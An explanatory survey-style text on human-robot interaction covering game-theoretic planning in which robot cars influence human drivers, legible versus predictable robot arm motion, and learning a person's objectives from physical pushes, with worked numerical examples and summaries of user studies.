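Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, simplified the game by letting the robot choose first, which makes it a leader-follower game, or Stackelberg game. In the doorway, the robot predicts the person's best response to each of its options. If the robot goes, the person will wait and the robot will lose nothing. If the robot waits, the person will go and the robot will lose 2, so the robot chooses to go.

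If the person leads instead, the person moves first and the robot reacts. The designer assumes this order when setting up the game. For example, the driving controller in *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026) takes an input of 0 or 1 that specifies whether the car is the leader.

Sadigh and colleagues first used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate a driver's reward from demonstrations in a simulator. Their planner assumes that the driver can extrapolate the car's movement over the next few moments and will respond in the way that best serves that reward. It then looks for the plan that gives the car the most reward once the driver has responded. To improve a plan, it calculates how a small change in the car's action would alter the car's reward:

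total effect = direct effect + (effect of the driver's action on the car's reward × effect of the car's action on the driver's)

A planner that treats the driver as a moving obstacle sets the second term to zero. If the planner includes that term, the car can gain by changing what the driver does.

Ten licensed drivers took part in the experiments, using a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. The researchers rewarded the autonomous car for particular effects on the drivers, without specifying how it should achieve them. The car merged in front of drivers to slow them down, straddled two lanes to make them change lanes, and backed up slightly at an intersection to get them to cross first. Each manoeuvre had the intended effect compared with a car that had no such reward, although the drivers did not respond exactly as the model predicted. The car also merged in front of people when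 its only goal was to reach its destination sooner.

The tests measured drivers' speed, position and order of crossing, so they show that a robot car can change how people drive, but not whether people mind. They also took place in a simulator, where nobody could get hurt, and each involved one human driver.

A real person may also fail to respond. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) partly allows for this by giving the follower a noisy decision rule. In the doorway example, suppose there is some chance that the person hasn't seen the robot and will keep walking. The expected penalty for going ahead is 10 times that chance and the penalty for waiting is 2, so the robot goes whenever the chance is below 20%. That is far too risky with hot coffee. If the penalty for a collision is 1,000 instead, the robot goes only when the chance is below 0.2%. A larger penalty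 protects people who haven't noticed the robot, but it makes no difference to those who have, because the robot still predicts that they will give way.

### When both sides keep learning

People respond differently to a robot, and it can learn how a particular person responds by testing them. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) gave a robot car an extra reward for actions that would reduce its uncertainty about the driver of another car. As a result, it inched forward at an intersection to see whether the driver was paying attention. It estimated driving style better than a car that only watched.

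Suppose attentive people in the doorway slow down 90% of the time when the robot creeps forward, and distracted people slow down 20% of the time. Starting from even odds, the robot estimates an 82% probability that somebody who slows is attentive, and an 89% probability that somebody who doesn't is distracted. If the robot hangs back, both kinds of people walk through and it learns nothing about which kind they are. The black-box car in Swamy and colleagues' simulation had this problem because it never tried to merge, so it never observed a driver yielding.

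Other robots try to influence how their partner's strategy changes. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (2025) treats leading and following as roles that a driver can switch between. Its planner predicts how the autonomous car's motion will affect the driver's role and uses that prediction to choose a trajectory. So far, this has been done only at a simulated intersection. In *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022) describe earlier work on air hockey robots that learned how each block changed the opponent's next shot, then blocked in ways that led to easier shots.

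People learn about the robot as well. Sagheb and colleagues had 45 people online and 10 in a driving simulator meet the same leader-follower car 36 times, across a highway, an intersection and a roundabout. The car was designed to slow them down, and at first it did. By the end, the online participants passed it more often and the simulator drivers got farther along the road. The drivers had practised until they reached expert scores, so they probably improved by learning about the car rather than about driving. At the roundabout, online participants rarely yielded even at the start, and the change was not statistically significant.

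The doorway game suggests why the influence fades. A leader does well only if the follower believes it will carry out its plan, but a robot built to avoid collisions will eventually back off, and anyone who discovers this can go first.

As a remedy, Sagheb and colleagues rewarded a drone for keeping people unsure whether it would avoid a collision. In practice, it switched at random between backing off early and late, while an ordinary leader-follower drone always backed off at the same distance. Eleven people crossed each drone's path 25 times while carrying blocks across a room. The unpredictable drone spent less time reversing, which means people gave way to it more. The ordinary drone reversed somewhat more in later crossings, but that difference could have been due to chance.

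In these experiments the person and the robot had partly different goals, which is common outside the laboratory. Research has mostly assumed a shared goal, according to *M.I.L.E* (2026), an IEEE RO-MAN workshop on robots and people whose goals only partly overlap. One way to measure the overlap is social value orientation, which describes how selfish or altruistic a person is. *Learning and control for interactions in mixed human-robot environments* uses it to improve predictions of human behaviour.

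In the block-carrying experiment by Stratton and colleagues, the people and the robot also had separate goals, and neither side knew exactly where the other was going. When the robot cooperated to avoid a collision, people often did not cooperate in return, and the robot's performance suffered. Trautman and colleagues' success in the cafeteria therefore doesn't guarantee that people will make room for a robot in a cramped workplace, where they have a job to finish.

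### Does this reward pushing people around?

The objection to leader-follower planning predates Sadigh and colleagues' work on the car. In his thesis, Trautman considered predicting people's movements as a response to whatever path the robot chose. He rejected the idea for crowds, warning that a robot that assumes everyone will give way would be obnoxious and overaggressive, and could be dangerous.

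Sadigh argues in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* that influence is already part of driving. A driver who nudges into a busy lane gets others to slow down, and a car that never did so might wait a long time. The overview describes cars designed to influence human drivers as more assertive, more efficient and, in many settings, safer. This is a fair defence of merging, but it leaves open how much assertiveness is too much.

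Learning makes the objection harder to dismiss, because yielding is poor evidence of what somebody wants. Suppose the robot is unsure whether waiting at the doorway has a utility of −2 or −8 for the person, and that not waiting would lead to a collision with a utility of −10. Under the noisily rational model with β at 1, the person gives way 99.97% of the time if the utility of waiting is −2, and 88% of the time if it is −8. After ten yields in a row, the probability the robot assigns to −2 rises from 50% to 78%. But somebody who hates waiting would also yield ten times in a row more than a quarter of the time, so the robot can mistake fear of a collision for patience.

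Designers could penalize the robot for influencing people. Ziebart and colleagues' planner already weighs the robot's travel time against the disruption it causes. In the doorway example, the person would have walked straight through if the robot had not been there, so a penalty of more than 2 for making them wait would lead the robot to wait instead. In a dense crowd, though, almost any path makes somebody step aside, and a heavy penalty makes the robot freeze again. The penalty would also discourage helpful influence, such as backing up to let a driver go first. *Influence-Aware Safety for Human-Robot Interaction* (Pandya, 2025) argues for modelling a robot's influence explicitly so that the robot can use it to keep people safe.

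A more selective version counts the person's reward as well as the robot's. If the robot weights the two equally, it scores either order the same when waiting would lower each one's reward by 2, but it lets the person go first if waiting would lower the person's reward by 4 and its own by only 2. Some evidence suggests this can help both sides. When 21 people merged alongside a simulated car set to six levels of selfishness, both the person and the car merged faster at a level that balanced their rewards. But the robot has to know how much waiting lowers the person's reward, and it can't work that out just by watching them yield.

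Another approach is to assume no cooperation at all. The simulated pedestrians in *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026) avoid one another but never react to the robot, so it gains nothing by forcing its way through. The simulation puts 20 pedestrians in a space 12 metres square, or about 0.14 per square metre. In the Caltech cafeteria, the planner that ignored cooperation was unsafe in more than half of its runs once the density reached 0.3 people per square metre. Assuming no cooperation therefore looks reasonable in a quiet corridor but poor in a lunchtime crowd. It is also a useful test for robots that expect cooperation. *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds* (2023) includes a condition in which a person walks straight at normal speed and the robot must do all the avoiding.

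The robot could instead make its influence visible by behaving in a way that people can anticipate. *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (2023) examines when a leader in repeated encounters gains by choosing a strategy that the follower can easily infer, even if another would work better against a follower who already knew the leader's strategy. Its example is a junction where a car and a human driver both have yield signs. If neither stops, the car has to brake hard, so it helps if the driver can tell what the car will do.

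When people can see how a robot is influencing them, they also have a chance to refuse. The drivers in Sagheb and colleagues' study did so once they understood the car, while the drone kept its influence by being too unpredictable to give people that chance. An influence that continues after people understand it is more likely to suit them too, as when a robot clearly stops short of a doorway to let someone through. But the drivers needed repeated encounters to understand the car, and a hospital visitor may meet a robot only once. Understanding also doesn't help much when the robot is heavy, because a person who can see that a cart isn't going to stop will still get out of its way.

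## How can a robot's motion show what it is about to do?

People need to be able to tell what a robot is about to do before they can decide whether to make room for it. The arm with the mug could announce its destination aloud, or it could take a path that makes the destination obvious. Motion is legible if an observer can infer the robot's goal from it early and with confidence, and predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect.

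Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa distinguished predictable motion from legible motion in 2013, when roboticists tended to assume that a robot moving as expected would also make its intentions clear. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) describes the two properties as inferences in opposite directions. An observer infers the motion from a known goal when judging predictability, and infers the goal from the motion when reading legible motion. Handwriting is similar, in that people write their diaries in a quick, predictable hand but write more legibly and less typically for a stranger to read.

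The two properties coincide when only one goal could explain the motion. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) gives the example of a corridor, where a robot going to one end would have no reason to take an efficient path towards the other. But if the robot could be taking the mug to either of two side-by-side coasters, the efficient paths to them start out almost the same, so the person learns little from watching the expected path.

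### From motion to goal

Dragan and Srinivasa assume that people expect a robot to be efficient. They represent this expectation with a cost function, C, which is lower for more efficient trajectories. The most predictable trajectory to a goal has the lowest cost. They score the predictability of any trajectory as exp(−C), which applies the noisily rational model to the robot's choices.

To infer the goal, the observer considers how likely a robot heading for each goal would be to start out this way. An exact answer would add up the probabilities of all the paths to that goal that begin with the observed segment, then divide by the total for all the paths to that goal. Dragan and Srinivasa approximate each sum using only the cheapest path in it, which gives

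P(G | path so far) = (1/Z) × P(G) × exp(−C(path so far) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

G is a candidate goal, S is the starting point and Q is the robot's present position. V_G(Q) and V_G(S) are the lowest costs of reaching G from Q and from S. P(G) is the observer's belief in the goal before the robot moves, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1. The fraction compares the best route to G that includes the observed segment with the best route overall. The more the observed segment adds to the cost of reaching a goal, compared with the best route, the lower that goal's probability.

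The legibility score is a weighted average of the observer's belief in the true goal, G*, over the whole movement:

legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to time t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) is usually T − t, where T is the duration of the movement, so early beliefs count most. A score of 1 would mean the observer was certain of the right goal from the start.

### A detour that helps

Suppose the mug starts at (0, 0) and can go to a coaster on the left at (−1, 4) or one on the right at (1, 4), in units of 10 centimetres. The cost function is path length, the observer initially considers both coasters equally likely, and the robot is heading for the one on the right. The coasters are equally far from the start, and the distance already travelled is the same for either goal, so these terms cancel and only the remaining distance to each coaster affects the observer's belief.

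Halfway along the straight line, at (0.5, 2), the mug is 2.06 units from the right-hand coaster and 2.50 from the left-hand one. The observer's belief in the right-hand coaster is

exp(−2.06) / (exp(−2.06) + exp(−2.50)) ≈ 61%.

If the mug goes through (1.5, 2) instead, it is still 2.06 units from the right-hand coaster but 3.20 from the other, and the belief rises to 76%. This lengthens the whole path from 4.12 to 4.56 units, or by about 11%.

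| Share of time elapsed | Belief in the right-hand coaster, straight path | Belief in the right-hand coaster, detour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| A quarter | 54% | 61% |
| Half | 61% | 76% |
| Three quarters | 73% | 81% |
| All | 88% | 88% |

Weighting these five moments by the time remaining gives a legibility score of about 0.56 for the straight path and 0.62 for the detour. The belief is only 88% even on arrival, because the model includes some chance that the mug will move on to the other coaster.

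These percentages depend on the units. If the same distances were in centimetres, the belief halfway along the straight path would be 99%, and the robot would have little reason to take a detour. Choosing the units therefore has the same effect as choosing β, and amounts to an assumption about how much an observer infers from small differences. Goyal and colleagues make this assumption explicit by dividing the cost by a number, λ, that represents inattention. When λ is 2, the beliefs at the halfway point fall from 61% to 55% for the straight path and from 76% to 64% for the detour.

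The arm has to exaggerate its motion more when the coasters are closer together. If there is a third coaster between them, the clearest path to it is straight, because a swerve to either side would suggest that the arm is heading for the coaster on that side.

### Why the detour needs a limit

To generate a legible path, the planner starts from the predictable one and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the legibility score. Nothing in the score limits how far the path can move. If the mug passes through (3, 2), the observer's belief at that point is 84%, and the path is 1.56 times as long as the straight line. Moving the mug a metre to the side, through (10, 2), raises the belief to 88% but makes the path 4.7 times as long as the straight line.

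The score keeps rising because the distance already travelled cancels out when the model compares the two coasters. A huge swing to the right is a bad way to reach the right-hand coaster but a worse way to reach the left-hand one, and the model considers no other goals. A person watching would start to wonder whether the arm was broken or going somewhere else. A robot that predicts human reaches from a fixed list of goals makes the same mistake.

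Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, prove that this can happen with their own cost function, which adds up squared speed over time and makes a straight line at constant speed the most predictable path. With two goals, a planner without a limit can make the motion arbitrarily unpredictable. To prevent this, they cap the cost and call the limit a trust region. Once the path reaches the cap, the planner removes the part of each nudge that would raise the cost. In the coaster example, a cap of 4.6 units would allow the detour through (1.5, 2) but rule out the wider ones. The cap keeps the planner away from paths where its model of the observer fails, though it doesn't correct the model.

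To find the limit, the researchers recruited 320 people online and got usable data from 297. Each person watched a slow video of a dot moving towards one of two goals and stopped it when they felt sure which goal it was heading for. One group saw the predictable path, and six others saw paths with caps that doubled from 10 to 320. Scores, which rewarded early correct answers, rose until the cap reached 40 and then levelled off. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, scores did not fall significantly even at 320.

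With the loosest cap, people either guessed at the very beginning or waited until the end, so their scores did not reflect their confusion in between. In a follow-up, 90 people watched the first half of a path and then had to answer. Those who saw the path with a cap of 40 were more confident and more often right than those who saw the predictable path or the one with a cap of 320. Those who saw the most exaggerated path were also more inclined to believe that the dot was heading for neither goal.

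This is good evidence for having a cap, but the number 40 applies to one cost function and one scene with a dot. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that a robot could learn the right cap from each user or set it according to how ambiguous the scene is. They also found that a legible path can pass closer to an obstacle than people expect, if that helps rule out the other goal. At the table, the arm might carry the coffee nearer to the laptop to make its destination clear. A cap on total cost doesn't necessarily prevent that, so the robot must also keep a minimum distance from the laptop.

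### What people expect of an arm

An observer's expectations are easy to guess for a dot on a screen but harder for an arm with elbows and fingers. Dragan and Srinivasa's 2014 paper also describes an online study in which 432 participants watched videos of a dot, a person or the two-armed robot HERB moving towards one of two objects. Each video had two versions, one scoring higher on predictability and the other on legibility. Some participants drew the path they expected, then rated how well the video matched it on a seven-point scale. Others stopped the video as soon as they knew which object was the goal.

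On average, people rated the predictable paths 0.8 points closer to their expectations than the legible ones. The legible paths scored an average of 6.75 for quick and correct guesses, compared with 5.73 for the predictable paths and about 2.5 for random guessing. Both effects were in the direction the theory predicted but small. The choice of path explained only about 2% of the variation in people's answers. The paths in the videos also differed only modestly in legibility, at least for HERB, whose two paths had calculated scores of 0.67 and 0.63.

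When participants drew the path they expected HERB to take, many drew something closer to the legible path than to the supposedly predictable one. The researchers then asked five new people how they thought HERB would reach for the object and why, and got five different answers. One thought HERB's hand was so big that it would have to swing wide to avoid knocking over the other object. Another thought HERB would move one joint at a time. A third expected it to grasp the bottle from above, and a fourth thought it would push against the other object for support. All five expected some kind of efficiency, but each had a different idea of what the robot could do.

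A robot therefore needs a better observer model, which predicts how a particular observer will interpret its motion. Designers usually write these models by hand. They can improve them by calculating legibility from the observer's point of view, projecting the path and the goals onto the plane the person sees. This matters because a swing that looks wide from above may be invisible to somebody sitting directly in line with it.

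Another option is to learn the model from data. In *SLOT-V*, Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022) trained a neural network to estimate how strongly each point on a path suggests each goal. In simulation, the network closely reproduced several hand-written models, including Dragan and Srinivasa's, and it still worked when the number and positions of the objects changed. It could learn from people's guesses in the same way, but in these experiments the training labels came from the hand-written models. The results therefore show that the network is flexible enough to represent existing models, but not whether it would predict people's guesses better than those models do.

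People could also learn what to expect from the robot. Dragan and Srinivasa report preliminary results in which familiarity made a robot's motion more predictable, but with severe limitations, especially when the motion was unnatural. Familiarity might be enough for someone who works beside the same arm every day, but it would not help a visitor.

### Working with a legible arm

Watching a video of a robot is easier than working beside one, and guessing the robot's goal sooner is only useful if the person can act on the guess. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) had 18 people prepare tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot reached for one of four coloured cups, and the participant gathered ingredients from bins of the matching colour, so anyone who identified the cup early could start gathering early.

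Every participant worked with functional, predictable and legible motion, all of which took the same amount of time. Functional motion came from a standard planner that looks for any collision-free path, and it often made the arm twist. The researchers measured coordination time, which ran from the start of the robot's movement until the participant named the right cup or reached for the right ingredients.

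When the cups stood close together, coordination was fastest with legible motion, slower with predictable motion and slowest with functional motion. Coordination time was 33% shorter with legible than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 participants were faster with legible motion. When the cups were farther apart, legible and predictable motion did equally well, as the theory predicts. The comparison with functional motion is less fair because the researchers deliberately chose the least legible path from a small set that the planner had produced.

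Participants did not complete the whole task significantly faster with legible motion than with predictable motion. Some identified the cup early but then hesitated and looked back at the robot to check. Twelve of the 18 preferred legible motion overall, though they felt no safer with it.

Participants also tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable, although it was less efficient. Some called it "direct" or "efficient", and some wrongly described the predictable motion as heading for the wrong cup at first. Dragan and colleagues call this rationalisation, meaning that people mistook the motion that was easiest to work with for the one they would have expected. To check, they asked 16 people online to imagine the robot's reach and then watch both versions, with no task that depended on guessing the cup. These people chose the predictable version about 70% of the time. Researchers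 who ask users whether a robot moves "as expected" may therefore be measuring how easy it was to work with. If a robot learned its observer model from such ratings, the model would have the same error.

People even saw purpose in the functional motion, which had none. One participant said that the robot had "tricked" them, and another thought it was searching before choosing a cup. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites earlier findings that people give a robot more informative feedback when they can tell from its motion what it is about to do.

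A robot sometimes needs to reveal a goal other than its destination. In a hallway, for example, people can already tell which end the robot is going to, but they need to know which side it will pass on. Goyal and colleagues had 45 people walk back and forth along a hallway, putting stickers on a board at each end, while a robot drove the other way. When the robot's motion signalled its passing side rather than its destination, people walked more smoothly, found the encounters less demanding and judged the robot more competent. The robot did best when it could update its choice of side during the encounter.

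In a second study, also with 45 people, legible motion still helped participants walk smoothly when the researchers distracted them, although their ratings did not consistently reflect the benefit. A robot arm could do the same by showing which side of the person's hand the mug will pass on before showing which coaster it is going to.

### Evidence against exaggeration

Exaggerating a motion doesn't always help, and people rarely do it themselves. In *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions*, Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues (2018) asked 14 people to pick up one of two bottles, once normally and once in a way that would tell an observer which bottle they wanted, in either order. Few people exaggerated their path when trying to communicate. Participants moved more slowly, taking 750 milliseconds instead of 650, and opened their hand fully earlier in the movement. Many also changed their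 grip, for example by taking one bottle from the side and the other from above.

The researchers then applied every combination of these cues to a simulated arm and showed the videos to 30 people. A correct guess scored the fraction of the video that had played, and a wrong guess scored 1, so lower scores were better.

| Cues in the arm's motion | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.53 |
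| Exaggerated path | 0.63 |
| Slower motion and changed grip | 0.46 |
| All four cues | 0.44 |

Exaggeration on its own made people's guesses worse. Kebüde and colleagues suggest that the screen made depth hard to judge, and that exaggeration may need to account for the viewpoint and the positions of the objects. Their exaggerated path also copied one participant's reach from the first experiment, and no planner had optimised it for legibility, so the result is better evidence against swinging wide as a general rule than against Dragan and Srinivasa's method. The scoring may explain part of the benefit of slower motion, because someone who takes the same number of seconds to decide scores better on a longer video.

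Kebüde and colleagues also cite two earlier comparisons that are more directly relevant to the theory. In one, straight motions conveyed a robot's intent better than the kind of curved motion that Dragan and Srinivasa call legible. In the other, by Bodden and colleagues in 2016, simple or straight motions could be as expressive as legible ones, depending on how humanlike the robot was. This may be because a straight line is already a strong cue for people who expect straight lines, but its meaning changes when they don't know how the robot normally moves. Overall, the evidence favours legible motion when the goals are close together and the planner has a reasonable model of the observer. A designer who lacks such a model might do better to try changing the grip or speed before curving the path.

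### How much to reveal, and to whom

The original planners produce one path for a given cap, but the right amount of exaggeration depends on the situation. If the seated person is looking away, an 11% detour wastes time. In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) built a planner with adjustable legibility. A diffusion model is a neural network that turns random noise into an output, here a path, in a series of small steps. They generated many curved paths to each goal, scored how well each path distinguished that goal from the alternatives, and ranked the scores from −1 to 1. They then trained one diffusion model to generate a path for any requested rank and another to convert the path into robot actions.

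With the dial at 1, the simulated arm's paths were about as legible as those of the best earlier diffusion method. Legibility fell smoothly as the dial turned towards −1, which produces deliberately ambiguous motion. Shi and colleagues label 0 as predictable, but the scale is a ranking, so 0 is only the middle of their collection and need not match what a person expects. No people judged the paths. The robot must also still decide how legible to be. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) addresses part of this problem by arguing that the planner should consider how ambiguous the scene is.

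Several people may be watching a robot, each seeing only part of its path. In *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026) assign each observer a visible region and a motive between −1 and 1. The planner tries to reveal the robot's goal to observers with positive motives and hide it from those with negative ones. It can hide the goal by heading for a decoy first or by staying out of sight.

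In one simulated scene with three goals, a friendly observer could see only part of the floor. A path designed to be as legible as possible to someone with a full view never entered that part, and scored 0.33, the same as a blind guess. The straight line scored 0.44, and the new planner's path, which stayed in view longer, scored 0.45. In another scene, a friendly and an unfriendly observer had overlapping views. The planner raised the friendly observer's score from 0.44 to 0.54 while keeping the robot out of the unfriendly observer's sight.

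These results come from a flat, obstacle-free simulation in which formulas stand in for human observers, and the gain for the single friendly observer was tiny. Still, the first scene shows that exaggerated motion can fail because nobody sees it. Hiding a goal has honest uses, such as delivering a patient's medicine without other visitors learning who it is for. But the calculation that makes a robot's motion informative can also make it deceptive, and someone watching a single smooth reach can't tell whether the designer meant to inform or deceive them.

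A robot can also reveal its goal through the order of its actions. If it is making tea rather than coffee, fetching the tea bag before the cup makes this clear sooner, because both drinks need a cup. Persiani and Hellström use standard planning software to choose such orders in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*. Their method generates up to 200 different plans for the true goal. At each step of each plan, it calculates how efficient the actions so far would be for every candidate goal, then uses the same kind of exponential formula to turn the results into an observer's beliefs about the goal. It picks the plan with the best legibility score after subtracting a penalty for length.

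The penalty serves the same purpose as the cap on a path's cost. Without it, the plans chosen for a set of delivery problems were about three times as legible as the most efficient plans, but also about three times as long. With a small penalty, they were 43% more legible and 17% longer. With a penalty ten times larger, they were 6% more legible and 1% longer. In a block-stacking problem without the penalty, the plans were six times as long, because repeating some loops of actions kept raising the score. Persiani and Hellström did not test whether people could read any of these plans.

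When a robot helps someone control a robot arm, the user chooses the goal and the robot has to infer it. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) proposes motion that shows which goal the robot has inferred and how confident it is.

### Lights, words and arrows

Other signals may show a robot's intent better than motion does. *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (2026) lists gaze, lights, projections and augmented-reality cues as alternatives. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) compared several signals on Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. They showed 210 people short videos in which the robot was about to turn, start moving, pass somebody or deal with a pedestrian at a crossing. Participants chose what it would do next from six options, including "other".

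| Signal | Correct predictions (approximate) |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| Body motion, such as leaning or bowing | 44% |
| Lights | 58% |
| Spoken words | 82% |
| Written words | 88% |

Without a signal, people did about as well as random guessing, yet they rated their confidence at 4.7 out of 7. Body motion tripled their accuracy but slightly lowered their confidence. Two signals that agreed did not make people more accurate than a single explicit signal did.

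The test favoured words over motion, so the gap between them is less decisive than it looks. The spoken and written phrases more or less stated the answer, and the display was large and easy to see in every video. A real hallway may be noisy, and a passer-by may not read the language. The robot also followed the same path with every signal, so the body motion consisted of gestures added to that path, which no planner had optimised for legibility. The study therefore doesn't show how a well-planned detour would compare with a light.

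Cohen and colleagues mention paths projected on the ground as another option but did not test them. At the table, a projected arrow could point to the right-hand coaster before the arm moved, and the mug could then take the straight path, avoiding the 11% detour and any extra risk to the laptop. A light that only indicates left or right could distinguish between two coasters but not five. The arrow, however, needs a projector and a clear surface, and the arm or the person's hand may cover it. Someone watching the mug may also miss the arrow but will still see the mug move.

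Unlike motion, these signals can also fail to match what the arm is doing. If the person reaches out and the arm changes course, an arrow that still points to the old coaster is worse than no arrow. When Cohen and colleagues made two signals contradict each other, people were no less confident than they were with no signal, so the contradiction may not be enough to make someone pull their hand back. The robot should therefore update the arrow from the same plan that moves the arm, and slow down if the arrow and the arm's motion don't match.

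## What can a robot learn from being pushed and corrected?

Suppose a person can tell that the arm is taking the mug to the correct coaster, but thinks it is carrying the mug too high and pushes the arm down. The robot's designer can treat the push as a disturbance, in which case the arm should absorb it and return to its path, as it does under impedance control. Or the designer can treat the push as evidence that the robot has the wrong objective, in which case the arm should keep the mug low after the person lets go.

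Both readings can be expressed with Bayes' rule. If pushes are random, any given push is equally likely whatever the person wants, so the robot's beliefs about θ don't change. If people push on purpose, a downward push is more likely when the person wants the mug low, so the robot should update its beliefs. Neither reading is always right. A person who knocks the arm with an elbow while reaching for the laptop hasn't expressed a preference, but a robot that treats all contact as deliberate will still infer one.

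### From a push to new weights

Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, turned the second reading into an algorithm. They described the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the robot can't see part of the state. The hidden part is the person's reward weights, and each push is an observation that gives the robot information about them.

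An exact solution would be too slow, so they simplified the problem. The robot acts as though it will know θ a moment later, so it never moves just to learn more about θ, unlike the robot car that crept forward at an intersection to test a driver. It keeps a single best estimate of θ instead of a probability for every possible value. It also compares whole paths, which is quicker than working out the long-term value of each momentary force.

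Losey and colleagues measured how much these shortcuts reduced performance in a simulation with only two possible values of θ. The normalised regret, or loss of reward compared with the best path, was 0.55 for a slower method that kept the probability of each value and 0.62 for the fast method.

The algorithm first works out which path the person seems to want. A push acts on the arm at one moment, but the person presumably doesn't want a single sharp dip in an otherwise unchanged path. The algorithm therefore spreads the push along the planned path:

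intended path = planned path + μ × A⁻¹ × push

Here μ sets how far a push of a given strength bends the path, and the matrix A ties each point to its neighbours so the bend is gradual. The start and end stay fixed. If a push lowers the middle point of a path with seven evenly spaced points by 6 centimetres, the matrix that Losey and colleagues used lowers the points on either side by 4 centimetres and the next ones by 2.

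Next, the algorithm adds up each feature along both paths to get the totals Φ_planned and Φ_intended. The noisily rational model then gives the probability that someone with weights θ would ask for the intended path:

P(intended path | θ) ≈ exp(θ · (Φ_intended − Φ_planned) − λ × (size of the change)²)

The dot means multiplying each feature's difference by its weight and adding up the results. The last term, the penalty for effort, doesn't contain θ, so it doesn't affect which weights fit best.

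On its own, this formula would favour ever larger weights, since doubling θ doubles the apparent benefit of the push. The algorithm therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the old estimate, equal to (θ_new − θ_old)² / 2α for each feature. The best compromise is

θ_new = θ_old + α(Φ_intended − Φ_planned)

where α sets how much the robot learns from each push.

Suppose α is 0.5, the features are closeness to the table and closeness to the person, and both weights start at zero. The person presses the arm down, which adds 0.6 to the path's closeness to the table. They also accidentally pull it towards themselves, which adds 0.2 to its closeness to the person. The robot chooses the table weight θ that maximises 0.6θ − θ², which is 0.3. The same calculation gives 0.1 for the person weight. The robot has correctly learned that the person wants the mug lower, but has also wrongly concluded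 that they want it nearer to them.

Finally, the robot plans the best path for the new weights and follows it, still under impedance control. It replans from the start of the movement rather than from wherever the person has pushed the arm. If every new plan passed through the arm's current position, the arm would offer no resistance, so the person couldn't feel whether the plan still differed from what they wanted.

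In Losey and colleagues' simulations, a robot that learned weights needed fewer pushes than one that only followed the bent path, because each push changed just a stretch of the second robot's movement. The robot that learned weights kept a cup away from a laptop by itself after four corrections. Weights also apply in places the person hasn't touched, so if the route crosses a second table, the robot will carry the mug low there too.

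One weakness of the rule is that its updates don't depend on how much the robot has already learned. A tenth push that alters the features as much as the first did also changes the weights as much, so an accidental knock at the end of a long and successful task distorts them as much as one at the beginning.

### Less force, but no more predictable

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the algorithm with ten people from the University of California, Berkeley, all with technical backgrounds. A seven-jointed arm carried a cup and made one of three mistakes: it tilted the cup, lifted it too high above the table or passed it over a laptop. Participants corrected each mistake twice with the learning robot and twice with a robot that used impedance control alone. The researchers showed them the desired path beforehand and asked them to make the arm follow it with as little pushing as possible.

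On all three tasks, people used significantly less force with the learning robot and spent less of the 15-second movement pushing it. The cup's path also came closer to the desired one. Participants then rated both robots on seven-point scales, where higher scores were better.

| Rating | Impedance control alone | Learning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Understood what I wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| Needed little correction | 1.25 | 5.10 |
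| Worked with me | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| Easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 |
| Responses did not surprise me | 3.10 | 3.70 |

The first three differences are large, but the experiment's design partly guaranteed them. One of the statements used for the "understood" score was that the robot had learned from the participant's corrections, which the other robot couldn't do. The learning robot also had only one unknown weight in each task, so it could not attribute a push to the wrong feature. The experiment shows that learning from pushes works better than ignoring them when the robot already knows which feature a push is meant to correct.

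The last two differences were not statistically significant, although the researchers had expected people to find the learning robot more predictable. One participant said that after a hard push it sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode" and then do things correctly. The robot changed its plan mid-movement without showing what it had inferred, so people could feel understood and still not know what the arm would do next.

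### The part of a push that nobody meant

To deal with accidents like the pull towards the person, Losey and colleagues have the robot assume that each push is meant to change only one feature. Ideally, the robot would calculate how adjusting each feature's weight alone would change its best path, then pick the feature whose adjustment best matched the push. That takes too long, so the robot picks the feature that the push changed most, after all features are scaled to be equally sensitive.

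In the example, the push changed closeness to the table most. The one-at-a-time rule therefore raises that weight by 0.3, as before, and leaves the other weight at zero. The person can still teach the robot about another feature with a later push.

In simulation, a person whose corrections were noisy and tended to pull the arm towards their own body had to correct the robot during 5.24 time steps on average with the original, all-at-once rule, and 3.56 with the one-at-a-time rule. The two rules did equally well when the simulated person pushed perfectly.

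Twelve people then tried both rules on a real robot arm. In one task, the arm carried a cup too high. In the other, it also held the cup at the wrong angle. The researchers told participants which rule the robot was using and how it worked, but not how to push it.

| What the robot had learned by the end | Cup too high | Cup too high and tilted |
|---|---|---|
| Overall match with the correct weights | No significant difference | One-at-a-time better |
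| Angle of the cup | One-at-a-time better | One-at-a-time better |
| Height above the table | All-at-once better | One-at-a-time better |

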